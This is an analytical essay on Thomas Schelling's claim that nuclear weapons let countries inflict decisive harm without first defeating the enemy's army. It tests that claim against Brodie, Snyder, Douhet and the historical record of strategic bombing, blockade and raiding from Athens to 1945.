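# Hurting without first winning: how nuclear weapons separated punishment from military victory

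## Schelling's claim about hurting and winning

Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) was an American economist who applied the study of bargaining to war and shared the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics. His book *Arms and Influence* came out in 1966, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities with nuclear weapons and neither could realistically conquer the other. The first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, argues that armed force can take and hold things, and can also hurt people badly enough that they give something up to make the hurting stop. Writers on strategy had mostly studied taking and holding. Schelling thought nuclear weapons had made hurting at least as important. Previously, a country fighting a serious rival usually had to beat the rival's army before it could do anything decisive to the rival's people, but nuclear weapons let it skip that step.

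Schelling claims that nuclear weapons changed the order of events in war by letting a country inflict mass destruction on its enemy without first winning a military victory. He denies that the destructiveness itself is new. By August 1945, he writes, the United States could probably have exterminated the population of Japan without atomic bombs, through bombing, blockade, invasion and the deliberate spread of disease. Even an ice pick is enough to kill people who are defenceless, but it had taken years of fighting to make the Japanese defenceless.

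### The terms

Brute force means taking, holding or destroying something directly, without needing the other side to choose anything, as when someone drives a bulldozer through traffic. Coercion means changing what someone chooses to do by threatening harm that they can avoid by complying. Schelling illustrates the difference with an example from the American West. Soldiers who hunted down Comanches to exterminate them used brute force, while soldiers who raided Comanche villages to make the survivors behave used coercion, though the dead might look the same in both cases. Coercion relies on the power to hurt, which is the ability to cause people pain or loss. This power is useful because people will give something up to avoid being hurt. A kidnapper has very little other power, and can get a ransom only while the family believes that paying will bring the captive home.

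Threats can also obtain things that strength cannot. Schelling's example is the "come-along" hold in unarmed combat. A policeman can knock a man out, but then somebody has to carry him to jail. A come-along hold hurts as long as the man resists and eases when he walks, so he walks to jail himself. Brute force can accomplish only what needs no cooperation. The other government has to choose to sign a treaty, withdraw its troops or hand over a province in working order.

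Despite this versatility, coercion can fail in ways that brute force cannot. The victim must be able to suffer or to lose something; as Schelling remarks, threatening an unmanned vehicle with a collision does nothing. The victim must also know what the coercer wants and believe that giving it will end the harm, since a person who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to comply. Finally, there must be a concession that the victim would rather make than suffer the pain, and that the coercer values more than the pleasure of inflicting it. Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction written for military officers, draws a conclusion they tend to dislike, that even a very strong coercer does not control the outcome, since the party under threat makes the final decision.

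Coercive threats come in two kinds. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop an action before it happens, like a sign outside a house advertising a burglar alarm. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is a threat meant to make someone act or stop acting. Biddle's example is the Suez crisis of 1956, when President Eisenhower used economic and diplomatic threats to make Britain, France and Israel halt a military operation they had begun in Egypt. Someone trying to compel usually keeps punishing the other side until it complies, rather than waiting, as in deterrence, for it to act first.

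A threat of either kind can work by punishment, which harms something the enemy values if it makes the unwanted choice, or by denial, which keeps that choice from succeeding. During the Cold War, a promise to destroy Soviet cities if the Soviet army invaded Western Europe was a threat of punishment, while an allied army able to stop the invasion at the border would have been a threat of denial.

Military victory here means the defeat or collapse of the enemy's armed forces; control of the air or sea alone is not enough. Decoupling means that the ability to hurt an enemy's people no longer depends on defeating its armed forces. Cold War strategists used the same word for a different concern, Europeans' fear that the United States would keep its long-range nuclear forces out of a war in Europe. Yamashita describes this fear in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy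 during the Cold War*.

### The argument in five premises

Schelling does not number the steps, but they are all in the chapter.

1. Armies stood between an attacker and the enemy's people.
2. Decisive harm to those people therefore had to wait for military victory.
3. Nuclear weapons, and the aircraft and missiles that carry them, can reach the people while the army is still intact.
4. So a country no longer needs victory in order to hurt.
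5. Nor does victory keep the winner from harm.

The first premise rests mostly on geography. Ground armies face each other across a front, and each shields its own country while trying to push into the other's. An invader can reach few civilians without a large breakthrough, which wrecks the defending army. The military part of the war was therefore usually over by the time an invader could hurt the population on a large scale.

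Schelling uses this to explain the long and ugly record of winners inflicting suffering on losers. Persians, Greeks and Romans killed the men of a defeated people and sold the women and children, and the defeated could not do the same in return. In a passage he takes from the Greek soldier Xenophon, a Persian commander burns a tribe's villages to frighten its neighbours into submission, but only after his troops have scattered the men defending them. Military victory was the "price of admission", and the gains came from the threats that followed. Schelling finds the same sequence in the First World War, when the Germans spared French civilians because they could not get at them without first breaking through the Allied lines, not because they hoped the Allies would spare German civilians.

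In June 1962 the American secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, proposed that even in a nuclear war the United States should aim at the enemy's forces and leave its cities alone. He described this as close to the way countries had approached war in the past. Schelling thought the proposal sensible but the description quite wrong, because the reasons for choosing the same targets would be almost entirely different. Earlier armies attacked each other because there was nothing else decisive to attack. A nuclear power that attacked only the enemy's forces would also be able to destroy the enemy's cities, but would hold back on condition that the enemy did the same.

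Premises 3 and 4 belong together, because if the weapons can get past an undefeated army, a country no longer has to beat that army before hurting the people behind it. Premise 5 also requires that the loser have nuclear weapons and still be able to fire them, since otherwise victory still protects the winner. If only one country has them, it can hurt its enemy without winning, but it has little to fear once it has won, and probably little before. Schelling's underlying thought is that two countries can both hurt each other even though their armies cannot both overpower each other. One army's strength offsets the other's, whereas suffering in one country does not reduce suffering in the other.

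The five premises concern what a country can do to an enemy it has not beaten, and none of them implies that hurting people gets the country what it wants. The chapter's closing thesis, that military strategy has become at least as much an art of coercion as a science of victory, also depends on the conditions for a bargain given above. A country could fail to meet those conditions no matter how many nuclear weapons it had.

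### Schelling's own limits on the claim

Schelling restricts his claim to wars between powers that were anything like equal, in the century that ended with the Second World War. Where one side was much stronger, hurting without a prior victory was an old practice. Julius Caesar sometimes met no opposition in Gaul and went straight to punishing the tribes. General Sheridan attacked the Cheyennes in their winter camps in 1868 because they could not move their stock and villages in the cold. In the 1920s and 1930s, British aircraft bombed Arabian tribesmen into submission. Civil wars are another exception, since terrorists often live among the people they attack and no army can stand between them. Schelling's main example is Algeria. On his account, nuclear weapons brought an existing practice into wars between great powers.

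He also limits the claim to decisive harm. In both world wars, civilians were harmed even while their armies were undefeated. The blockade of Germany hurt the whole country, and bombers and V-2 rockets flew over the front lines. Schelling says the V-2 could reach London but had no warhead worth carrying there. He writes that blockade and bombing alone were not quite decisive in Europe, at least within a tolerable time. He allows that they might have been enough against Japan, but only after ordinary fighting had brought American aircraft within range. The atomic bombs of August 1945 are his great exception to the rule that military force decided the war. He thinks their political target was the survivors in Tokyo, more than the dead of Hiroshima or the factories they worked in.

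Schelling's argument depends heavily on the word "decisive", which he never defines. He seems to use it to mean enough harm to make a government give in before its forces have collapsed. But whether a government gives in depends on how much it can endure and what it expects from surrender, as well as on how much harm an attacker can deliver. That makes premise 2 hard to test, because if a bombed country holds out, one can always say that the harm was not decisive. A fair test has to separate how much damage an attacker could do without first defeating the enemy's army from what that damage achieved.

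The last limit is that the claim may not hold even for nuclear weapons. After describing the difference that nuclear weapons make, Schelling adds: "At least they may make that difference. They also may not." Two gunfighters in a Western town can each kill the other, but usually only the slower one dies. Similarly, if a surprise attack can destroy the other side's weapons before it fires them, the attacker has won something like a military victory, which protects it from retaliation. Schelling left open whether nuclear weapons would make the difference, and premise 5 depends on the answer.

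### What Brodie and Snyder had already said

Large parts of the argument were twenty years old when *Arms and Influence* appeared. Bernard Brodie was a naval theorist at Yale in August 1945. Within days of Hiroshima, according to Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he had dropped sea power and started a book on nuclear strategy. The book came out the next year, and his best-known contribution to it is an essay on what the bomb meant for military planning.

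Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, wrote that the essential change was that the atomic bomb would concentrate violence in time, not that it would make war more violent, since TNT and incendiaries can also destroy a city. Schelling makes much the same point with his remark about the ice pick. Brodie also states premise 5 in full. An aggressor that must fear retaliation knows that even if it wins, it will suffer far more physical destruction than any defeated nation ever had, and no victory would be worth that. Retaliation doesn't have to be certain; a good chance of it, or even the belief that there is a good chance, is enough. This led to his most quoted conclusion, that the purpose of the armed forces had so far been to win wars, and "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

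Frederick Dunn, the director of the Yale institute where Brodie, Wolfers and their colleagues worked, shared this view. He wrote the introduction to their book, *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), which Brodie edited. In a draft from February 1946, Dunn grants that a great power might build up its strength and have a good chance of winning in the end, but asks what good that would be if it had lost its urban population in the meantime.

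Brodie did not go as far as Schelling, because he thought that ending a nuclear war would still require invasion. A country that had inflicted enormous damage on another would also want an admission of defeat and control of the territory. Some scientists had argued in private that the bomb made invasion superfluous, and Japan's surrender seemed to support them. Brodie replied that Japan was already strategically beaten and could not retaliate in kind. He therefore wanted one force for nuclear retaliation, another for invading and occupying the enemy, and a third for resisting invasion and organising relief at home. On this view, a country could hurt another without winning, but it could not end a war that way. Brodie also gave a paragraph to the possibility that the bomb might encourage blackmail of the sort Hitler had practised in the 1930s, an idea on which Schelling built a general theory.

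Schelling points out that the idea that two sides might restrain each other by the damage each could do is older than the bomb. In a footnote, he quotes Winston Churchill telling the House of Commons in November 1934 that, until some new discovery came along, the only direct defence on a great scale was the certainty of doing equal damage in return.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder introduced the distinction between punishment and denial in a Princeton research monograph of January 1959. Two years later, *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) offered a framework for choosing between forces that discourage an attack and forces that cope with one. According to a contemporary Kirkus review, Snyder argued that the weapons that deterred an attack had once been equally good for repelling it, until the long-range bomber and then nuclear weapons changed that. A strong frontier army can both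 deter an invader and stop him, whereas a nuclear missile aimed at his capital can only deter him. Schelling makes the same point when he says that the threat of a hundred million Soviet deaths is awesome as damage but useless for stopping a Soviet attack.

Yamashita shows what follows from the distinction with a simple formula, which he takes from the political scientist Alexander George. A threat is likely to deter when

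p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation, C is what the attack costs him, R is the damage he would suffer in return, and B is what he stands to gain. Solving for p gives p > B / (B + C + R). Take a gain worth 10, in whatever units. If cost and damage together come to 90, the attacker should hold back as soon as he puts the chance of retaliation above one in ten. If they come to only 10, the chance has to be better than even. Threats of punishment tend to be of the first sort, with enormous damage and a doubtful chance that anyone would carry them out, because doing so invites the same in return. Threats of denial are the reverse: a defending army will almost certainly fight, but the damage it does is smaller and easier to estimate in advance. The formula is crude (it treats a government as a gambler with known stakes), yet it does explain how a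 country might deter an attack with a threat that it would probably be mad to carry out.

Snyder warned that nobody could draw an absolutely sharp line between the two functions. Schelling illustrates the difficulty, though he writes of force and coercion. German bombs in 1940 threatened individual Londoners with pain and were meant to frighten them. To Churchill, the same bombs drained the war effort by delaying trains and keeping workers from their jobs, which was a problem he had to manage rather than a reason to make peace.

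Brodie argued before Schelling that even the winner of a war could expect harm, and Snyder had already distinguished punishing an attacker from stopping him. Schelling's own contribution seems to be the historical argument that armies once had to win before they could hurt the enemy's population and later did not, together with his account of pain as a means of bargaining. Historians still disagree about whether Brodie, Schelling or Albert Wohlstetter, another strategist of the period, was first to propose the related idea of a stable nuclear balance.

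### How the ideas stand now

That last dispute comes up in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026), a reassessment of Schelling by a historian at Johns Hopkins University. Gavin writes for people who look to the Cold War for guidance on newer technologies such as artificial intelligence. He admires Schelling's intellect but thinks much of that guidance is less sound than its reputation suggests.

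His main complaint is that Schelling recommended two things that conflict. With Morton Halperin, Schelling argued for a stable balance in which neither side could gain by striking first. At about the same time, he was working out how to use the risk of nuclear war to make an opponent back down. In a memo of July 1961, which President Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis, he proposed that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should do so mainly to show the Soviet leaders how dangerous the situation had become, rather than to destroy targets. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, saw that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans would reply with twelve, until somebody decided that the sensible thing was to strike first with everything.

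Nitze's objection is consistent with the claim that countries can now hurt each other without winning and, if anything, follows from it. When both sides have that ability and neither can take it from the other, a country that carries out a threat exposes itself to retaliation, and the victim knows this. The capacity to hurt is then very large but awkward to use for anything beyond deterring an attack on oneself. Gavin also notes that Schelling's ideas helped to inspire the American bombing of North Vietnam, which was meant to change its government's behaviour without defeating its army. He calls the bombing one of the most tragic operations in American military history.

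Gavin also objects to Schelling's use of the past. Schelling and his colleagues feared wars that nobody wanted, set off by surprise, accident or the pressure of military timetables, and they relied on the examples of July 1914 and Pearl Harbor. Most historians now see the First World War as the result of deliberate political choices. Pearl Harbor surprised the Americans tactically, but it followed months in which both governments knew that war was likely. Gavin argues more broadly that what states want from a weapon may matter more than what the weapon can do. In his account, a political settlement under which West Germany remained without nuclear weapons ended the danger over Berlin.

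These criticisms concern how Schelling explained the outbreak of wars, and they leave open whether he was right about the order in which winning and hurting came once a war had begun. They are still a reason for care with premises 1 and 2. Schelling covers some twenty-five centuries in a few pages, with examples he picked because they illustrate his point. He passes quickly over the cases that would count most against him, the blockades and bombing campaigns that reached civilians whose armies were still undefeated.

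## How far an undefeated army protected its people before 1945

Schelling's first two premises are historical claims that armies shielded their people and that decisive harm therefore had to wait for military victory. The Western Front of the First World War fits both well. Bombing, blockade and older kinds of raiding fit less well, because attackers used them to hurt civilians whose army was still fighting. How much these cases count against Schelling depends on whether the harm made anyone give in, how long that took, and whether the attacker had first won something short of military victory, such as control of the sea.

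### Armies on land

The trenches of the Western Front ran for about 700 kilometres from the North Sea to Switzerland, so neither side could go round the other. Going through was very hard too, and Giulio Douhet, an Italian general whose own country's army had been stuck in a similar stalemate against Austria, explained why with a small sum. Douhet (1921), in *The Command of the Air*, imagined one soldier in a trench behind barbed wire, and attackers who need a minute to cross the open ground in front of him. If he has a musket that fires once a minute, two attackers are enough, since he can hit only one of them. If he has a rifle that fires thirty rounds a minute, it takes thirty-one. (The defender in this sum never misses, but the proportion is what matters.)

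Attackers with enough guns and men could still take ground slowly. On the Somme in 1916, the British and French advanced about ten kilometres in four and a half months and were still far from any important German town. The large breakthrough Schelling has in mind cuts the defending army off from its supplies, and its government then usually asks for terms. France did so in June 1940, about six weeks after the German attack began. In 1918, the German army began to give way in August, and the German government signed an armistice in November, when almost all the fighting was still in France and Belgium.

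Artillery could fire over the front line, but to little effect. A German gun with a range of about 120 kilometres shelled Paris on and off for several months in 1918 and killed around 250 people.

The mechanism has so far worked as Schelling describes it, but a deep advance does not always end a war. In 1914 the German army overran most of Belgium and ten French departments and killed some 6,500 civilians in the first few months. It held the territory for four years, but neither government gave in. The invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 is a much bigger exception, and Schelling does not discuss it here. German troops advanced about a thousand kilometres and destroyed Soviet armies, yet the Soviet Union fought on for nearly four more years. Around 27 million Soviet people died, more than half of them civilians. The country was large enough to keep an army in the field despite losing a great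 deal of land and population.

The premise still largely holds here, since the Germans could kill on that scale only where they had already driven the Soviet army out. Most of the killing was also not coercion in Schelling's sense, because Hitler wanted the land and was not offering to stop in return for concessions. But the case does show that treating the army as a single unit is too simple, because an army can lose a third of a country, leave the people there defenceless, and go on protecting the rest.

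Besides geography, the enemy's own interests could keep civilians safe. In *The Diplomacy of Violence* Schelling says that between 1648 and the Napoleonic wars European monarchs had little reason to hurt one another's subjects, because they were fighting over provinces and burning a province made it worth less. They also had more in common with each other than with their own peoples, and bringing war directly to a fellow monarch's subjects might have encouraged revolution. If that is right, an unharmed population does not prove that its army protected it, because the enemy may have had no wish to harm it.

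### What people expected from the bomber

In most of his book, Douhet argues that the aeroplane had ended this kind of protection. In the World War, he writes, civilians beyond the range of the guns had lived in comparative safety, because no one could invade the enemy's territory without breaking his lines. Aircraft could now go far behind those lines "without first breaking through them". Schelling's third premise is the same claim, made about nuclear weapons forty-five years later.

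Douhet also calculated how many aircraft it would take. He assumed that 100 kilograms of explosive, incendiary or poison gas would destroy everything within 25 metres. Destroying a circle 500 metres across, which has a hundred times the area, would therefore take 10 tons. Casings would double the weight to about 20 tons, the load of ten aircraft carrying 2 tons each. A thousand bombers, with half of them flying each day, could therefore destroy fifty such circles daily. He thought that after a couple of days of this the people would rise up and demand peace, before their army and navy had finished mobilising.

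Douhet's evidence was thin. The town of Treviso, in north-eastern Italy, had taken about 75 tons of bombs in 32 raids over two and a half years. The first raids killed 30 people and wounded 50, after which the population left. Douhet reasoned, perhaps correctly, that the same weight of bombs dropped in a single day would have destroyed the town and killed nearly everyone in it, but nobody had tried such an attack.

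Douhet thought a country first had to win what he called command of the air, meaning that it could fly and its enemy could not. It would do this by bombing airfields and aircraft factories, since destroying the enemy's "nests and eggs" on the ground was easier than hunting his aircraft in the sky. Douhet is less clear about what should happen when both countries have strong air forces. In that case he advises each to bomb the other as hard as it can and endure the bombing it gets in return, since there may be no time to win command of the air first. But he usually holds that a country must first win in the air, as it once had to win on land.

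British governments took the threat of air attack very seriously. German airships and aeroplanes had killed about 1,300 civilians in London during the First World War, according to the Hoover Institution's review of *Bomber Boys*, and between the wars British analysts worked with scenarios of 600,000 dead and 1.2 million wounded. The historian Richard Overy (1992) reports in *Air Power and the Origins of Deterrence Theory before 1939* that the Air Staff told the government's defence committee to expect 20,000 casualties in London on the first day of a war and 150,000 within a week. In a 1936 novel by a retired air commodore, Britain falls in two days after an opening attack by just eighteen aircraft. Harold Macmillan later said that people in 1938 had thought of air warfare rather as people in 1960 thought of nuclear war.

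The main study of this thinking is *Deterrence before Hiroshima* (1966), by the political scientist George Quester. He found that people credited aircraft with apocalyptic powers almost from the first military flights, and that deterrence, limited war, tacit agreement and the balance of terror all appear in writing from 1900 to 1945. The book came out in the same year as Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, and Schelling cites it with approval. It corrects a natural misreading of Schelling by showing that people imagined hurting a country without first beating its army before the atomic bomb existed; a generation of politicians had believed that bombers could do it.

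The belief affected policy even though it was wrong. Shortly before the Munich agreement of September 1938, General Edmund Ironside wrote in his diary that exposing Britain to a German air attack would be suicide. President Roosevelt thought the German air force had worked as a deterrent at Munich, and pressed for a large American one. Yet Overy shows that the German air force of 1939 could not have mounted a serious strategic campaign against Britain, as it had found in its own surveys. A threat of pain depends on what the victim expects, and for a few years exaggerated expectations seem to have given Germany some of the deterrent effect of a real capability. Hardly anyone had seriously examined whether bombed civilians would demand peace.

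French and German officers generally thought that fighters, guns, shelters and evacuation would weaken an air attack. From 1937 the British government began to move money from bombers to fighters, over the objections of the Royal Air Force (RAF). Hugh Dowding, who commanded the RAF's fighters, predicted in February 1939 that German bombers would lose so many aircraft over Britain that their attack would stop within a month.

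### Bombing Britain and Germany

The first months of the war are poor evidence for either side of the argument, since both air forces were holding back. Quester says in an earlier article, *Bargaining and Bombing During World War II in Europe*, that restraints on bombing lasted unexpectedly long after the war began. British politicians had refused to let the RAF strike cities first, and the German air force's manual forbade terror attacks on cities. The restraints broke down during 1940.

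In the summer of 1940 the German air force tried to defeat the RAF's fighters over southern England and failed. It then bombed British cities until May 1941, mostly at night, when fighters had trouble finding the bombers, but Britain did not give in. Brodie, quoted by the editors of a reprint of Douhet, later called the daytime battle an outright victory for the defence and said that the Germans had quite literally been following Douhet's precepts. Overy's evidence makes the second claim doubtful, since German planners had thought that winning a war by bombing alone was an illusion. Overy's later book, *The Bombing War*, puts the number killed in Britain over the whole war at 60,595, according to a review by Stephenson (2013). The Air Staff had expected more than twice that many casualties in London in a week, although its figure included the wounded.

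Germany is the better test, because Britain and the United States tried much harder there and for longer. Late in 1944 the American government set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, with places for more than a thousand people, to find out what the bombing had done. Its staff followed the armies into Germany, went through factory records and questioned most of the surviving leaders. The Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) gives these tonnages, though it lists the RAF's figures as preliminary.

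| Period | Tons of bombs | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 16,000 | RAF |
| 1941 | 46,000 | RAF |
| 1943 | 150,700 | British and American, on Germany |
| July to December 1944 | 481,400 | British and American, on Germany |
| All of 1944 | 676,000 | RAF |

In the first years of the war, British bombers could fly over an undefeated German army but could do little damage. The RAF tried daylight raids in 1940 and gave them up because it lost too many aircraft. It then tried to hit oil plants and factories by night, but too often failed to find them. After that it turned to whole cities, which were easier to find. Even so, according to Overy, the RAF lost one bomber in 1942 for every two Germans it killed. Since a bomber carried between four and seven men, Britain probably lost more airmen that year, dead or captured, than the number of Germans it killed by bombing.

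The American air force believed that heavily armed bombers flying in tight formation could reach targets deep in Germany by day without fighter escorts. On 17 August 1943 it sent 200 to attack the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt and lost 36, or 18 per cent. On 14 October it sent 228 and lost 62, or 27 per cent, and another 138 came back damaged. At that rate a force without replacements would fall to about half its strength after two missions and a fifth after five. The Americans stopped flying beyond the range of their escorts and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months, during which the Germans dispersed the industry. The Survey found no evidence that the ball-bearing raids measurably affected essential war production.

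The P-51 Mustang, a fighter that could accompany the bombers deep into Germany, changed the campaign after it arrived in December 1943. Early in 1944 the escorts received orders to provoke German fighters and attack them at every opportunity, as well as protect the bombers. The Americans claimed to have destroyed over 1,100 German fighters in January, about the same number in February and over 1,200 in March. By the spring the German air force could no longer resist effectively, and on the day of the Normandy landings it had only 80 serviceable aircraft in the area.

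Douhet was right that an air force would have to win control of the air, but wrong to expect it to do so by bombing the enemy's airfields and aircraft factories. In the last week of February 1944 and the weeks after it, the Allies hit every known aircraft factory in Germany, yet German production rose. The German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. It lost control of the air because it was losing aircraft and experienced pilots in combat, and later because it ran out of fuel. The Allies had to fight a long battle against Germany's armed forces, with heavy losses, before they could bomb freely, much as an invading army had to break the other side's line.

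The effects after that were much greater. Output from Germany's synthetic oil plants fell from 316,000 tons a month before the attacks of May 1944 to 17,000 by September. Weekly freight loadings on the railways fell from about 900,000 cars in August 1944 to 214,000 in early March 1945. Both results were hard to achieve. The Allies had to attack the largest oil plant, at Leuna, 22 times over a year with more than 18,000 tons of bombs, because several thousand workers kept getting it running again.

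The death toll was terrible, though much smaller per ton of bombs than people had feared. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey put German deaths at no fewer than 305,000, with 780,000 wounded and 7.5 million homeless, while Overy puts deaths at 353,000. Dickinson (2019), in another review of Overy's book, gives more than 600,000 civilian deaths for Europe as a whole. According to the Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), the Allies dropped 1.36 million tons inside Germany's borders, enough by Douhet's calculation to destroy 68,000 of his circles. He was wrong partly because bombing was less accurate than he assumed. American airmen counted a bomb as on target if it fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, a circle only slightly larger than his, and only a fifth of the bombs they aimed at precision targets did.

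A few raids came much closer than the average to what people had feared before the war. The attacks on Hamburg in July and August 1943 destroyed about a third of the city's houses. The Survey repeated German estimates of 60,000 to 100,000 killed. The National's *Second World War bombings meticulously chronicled* gives Overy's figure as 37,000, about half of them killed in a single night. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that more attacks like it might bring a rapid end to the war, but no later raid had the same shock effect. In February 1945, ten weeks before Germany surrendered, a raid on Pforzheim, a town with fewer than 80,000 inhabitants before the war, killed 17,600 people, according to the official estimate quoted in the London Review of Books' review of *The Bombing War*.

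The bombing made Germans miserable but did not make them stop fighting. The Survey's interviewers concluded that people had lost faith in victory and in their leaders, and would have voted to leave the war well before it ended. But they lived in a police state and had no such vote, and most kept going to work. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues later found in treason trial records that bombing did weaken support for the regime (*Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*).

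Italy may be the exception. Stephenson writes that bombing caused a crisis of supplies and morale there and led the government that replaced Mussolini to ask for peace. But by the time it surrendered in September 1943, Italy had lost its army in North Africa and the Allies had taken Sicily, so one can't tell what bombing alone would have done.

The Survey says that Allied air power was "decisive in the war in Western Europe". That verdict covers everything aircraft did, including protecting convoys and supporting the invasion, so it does not show that hurting civilians was decisive. The Survey also thought that Germany's armies, still in the field at the start of 1945, would have had to stop fighting effectively within a few months because the economy was collapsing. This is the best evidence that bombing might eventually have made a land victory unnecessary. But ground armies had caused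 some of the collapse. Soviet troops took the Romanian oilfields in August 1944, and about a third of the fall in German steel output in the second half of that year came from lost territory. Such a collapse also works by denial, because it leaves the army without fuel and shells however much civilians are prepared to bear.

Schelling's judgment that bombing was not quite decisive in Europe on a tolerable schedule therefore seems fair. The campaign lasted nearly five years, and the Allies lost some 40,000 aircraft. Nearly 160,000 of their airmen were killed or captured, more than one for every two Germans killed if the Survey's minimum figure for German deaths is right.

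### A weapon that needed no air victory

Germany could strike London with the V-2 rocket without first winning a battle in the air. It fired the first V-2s at the city in September 1944, months after its air force had lost control of the sky over Germany's own cities. The rocket fell at several times the speed of sound, too fast for any gun or fighter to stop. Bombing did not prevent its production either. The Survey judged the attack on the rocket research station at Peenemünde ineffective because the Germans had moved V-2 production to an underground factory.

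The V-2 carried about a ton of explosive. Around 1,100 of them hit England in a little under seven months and killed some 2,700 people. Together they delivered about 1,100 tons of explosive, less than the roughly 1,850 tons of bombs the RAF dropped on an average day in 1944. The rockets stopped in March 1945, when the Allied armies were cutting off the launching sites in the Netherlands.

Schelling suggests that the V-2 can be seen as an attempt to stop the war before Germany lost it. A country might try this if it could hurt its enemy without first winning. The rocket could reach the enemy's capital over an undefeated army, navy and air force, but it couldn't do enough damage there to change any government's mind. By 1944 the heavy bomber could carry enough to wreck a city, but it could do so regularly only after a victory in the air.

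### Raiders who went round the army

The idea that armies shielded their people holds best when armies form a continuous line, which they did not do for most of history. In the early years of the Peloponnesian War (431–404 BC), each summer that the Spartans invaded Attica, the countryside around Athens, the Athenians declined to fight them on land. They moved behind the city's walls and let the Spartans burn the crops. The Athenian army was undefeated but left the countryside open to attack, which contradicts premise 1.

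The invasions did serious harm and nearly forced Athens to make peace. Crowding helped to spread a plague that killed perhaps a quarter of the population, and in 430 the Athenians sent envoys to Sparta to ask for terms. The envoys failed, and Athens fought on because it could bring in grain by ship as long as its navy ruled the sea. The Spartans never stayed more than about forty days at a time, and the burnt fields grew back. Sparta could do decisive harm only after it had won at sea. Its fleet destroyed the Athenian fleet, Athens could no longer feed itself, and the city surrendered in 404, after twenty-seven years of war.

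The English tried something similar in France during the Hundred Years' War. In the autumn of 1355 Edward III's son, the Black Prince, rode from Bordeaux almost to the Mediterranean and back, burning around 500 towns and villages while a French army stayed behind the walls of Toulouse. Raids like this cut royal tax revenue and made the king look unable to protect his subjects. But the French made large concessions only in 1360, four years after the Prince had beaten their army at Poitiers and captured the king. The historian Clifford Rogers has argued that the English raided partly to provoke such a battle. If so, hurting the people was a means to victory rather than a substitute for it. From 1369 a new French king mostly refused to fight, and the raids stopped working. In 1373 an English force marched from Calais to Bordeaux without winning anything and lost a large part of its men and horses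 to hunger and cold.

General Sherman's march through Georgia in 1864 was a modern version of these raids. The Confederate army facing him had left for Tennessee, so he could do as he liked with the country he marched through, even though the main Confederate army was still holding out in Virginia. Schelling remarks that the march might have made as much sense, or more, if the North had been losing. He may be right, but the North was not losing, and the war ended soon after the army in Virginia surrendered.

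The Viking raids are a stronger exception to the rule that an undefeated army protected its people. The Vikings came by sea and up the rivers, attacked whatever was badly defended, and left before the king's army could catch them. In 845 Charles the Bald paid a fleet 7,000 pounds of silver to leave Paris. English kings later paid repeatedly, and the sums in the *Anglo-Saxon Chronicle* rise from 10,000 pounds in 991 to 48,000 in 1012. The raiders sometimes fought battles first, and beat a local force at Maldon in 991, but they had not destroyed the kingdom's ability to fight. They coerced it by punishing its people, and this worked within months.

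Two features of the case limit what it proves. First, the raiders wanted money, which a kingdom could pay and survive. Harm that is enough to extract silver may be far too little to force a surrender, so whether harm is decisive depends partly on the size of the demand. When the Danish king Cnut wanted England itself, he had to win it by fighting, in 1016. Second, paying did not end the raids, since it gave the raiders a reason to come back.

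The punitive expeditions that Schelling sets aside as wars between unequal powers resemble the Viking raids, except that the attacker was the stronger side. If the people ran into the bush, the attacker burned their villages until they accepted his terms. British airmen refined this method between the wars. In a 1937 lecture that Schelling quotes, the future head of the RAF explained that a tribe had to have an alternative to being bombed, and that the government had to tell it in the clearest terms what that was. Britain valued this way of policing its empire so much that it refused to accept a total ban on bombing at the disarmament talks of the early 1930s, as Overy describes. Air policing was often quick and often worked, but the British did not have to fight for control of the air because the people they bombed had no aircraft.

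### The blockade of Germany, 1914–1919

The blockade of Germany in the First World War is the most serious counterexample, because the war was between equals and the blockade killed hundreds of thousands of civilians while the German army was deep in France and Russia. Britain closed the Channel and the northern exits of the North Sea to ships bound for Germany, and pressed neutral countries not to pass goods on. By the winter of 1916–17, many German townspeople were living largely on turnips.

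In December 1918 the German health authorities put civilian deaths from the blockade at about 763,000. A German study published ten years later put them at 424,000. The figures differ partly because a blockade kills indirectly. Historians have to estimate how many more people died than would have in peacetime, and the result depends on what they take as normal. The lower figure also leaves out some 200,000 influenza deaths, whereas Schelling counts Germans who died of influenza among the blockade's victims. Hunger also had other causes. The war had taken farm workers, horses and the nitrogen needed for fertiliser, and the government managed rationing badly. Politics was a factor too, because Germany was trying to get the blockade lifted when the higher estimate appeared. Some historians add up to a quarter of a million deaths in the months after the armistice, which would take the highest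 estimates to around a million.

Even the lowest figure is higher than Overy's total for German deaths from bombing in the Second World War. Premise 2 is therefore false if it means that an undefeated army kept its people safe from mass death.

Hunger contributed to the strikes of 1918 and to the revolution that November, but only after four years and together with the army's defeat in the field, so one can't say which would have been enough alone. It is also unclear what the British meant the blockade to do. Schelling notes that people defended blockades as a way both to make war unendurable for civilians and to weaken the army, and that nobody had to choose. The Germans treated it as an attack on civilians and justified their airship raids of 1915–16 as retaliation, according to the History News Network.

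The blockade also needed a kind of victory first. The German fleet was never destroyed, but it could not get past the British fleet to reopen the trade routes, which gave Britain control of the sea for most purposes. Germany then tried to starve Britain with submarines, without having that control, and came close in 1917. After the armistice, the blockade came much closer to Schelling's usual sequence. The Allies kept it up until July 1919, though they let in some food from March, and used it to press a beaten Germany into signing the peace treaty.

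The Second World War also provides evidence for premise 1. Britain blockaded Germany again, but this time Germans did not starve. The Survey found that they had enough to eat throughout the war, with about as many calories as the British. This was partly because the German army had conquered much of Europe and could feed Germans by taking food from the people who lived there, starving them. A successful army could therefore protect its people from a blockade even though it couldn't sink the blockading fleet.

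### What is left of the premise

Premise 1 is true of continuous fronts such as the one in France, but not of Attica, fourteenth-century France or anywhere Viking ships could reach. Premise 2 is nearly true if "decisive harm" means harm that makes a government accept defeat, but false if it means a great many deaths.

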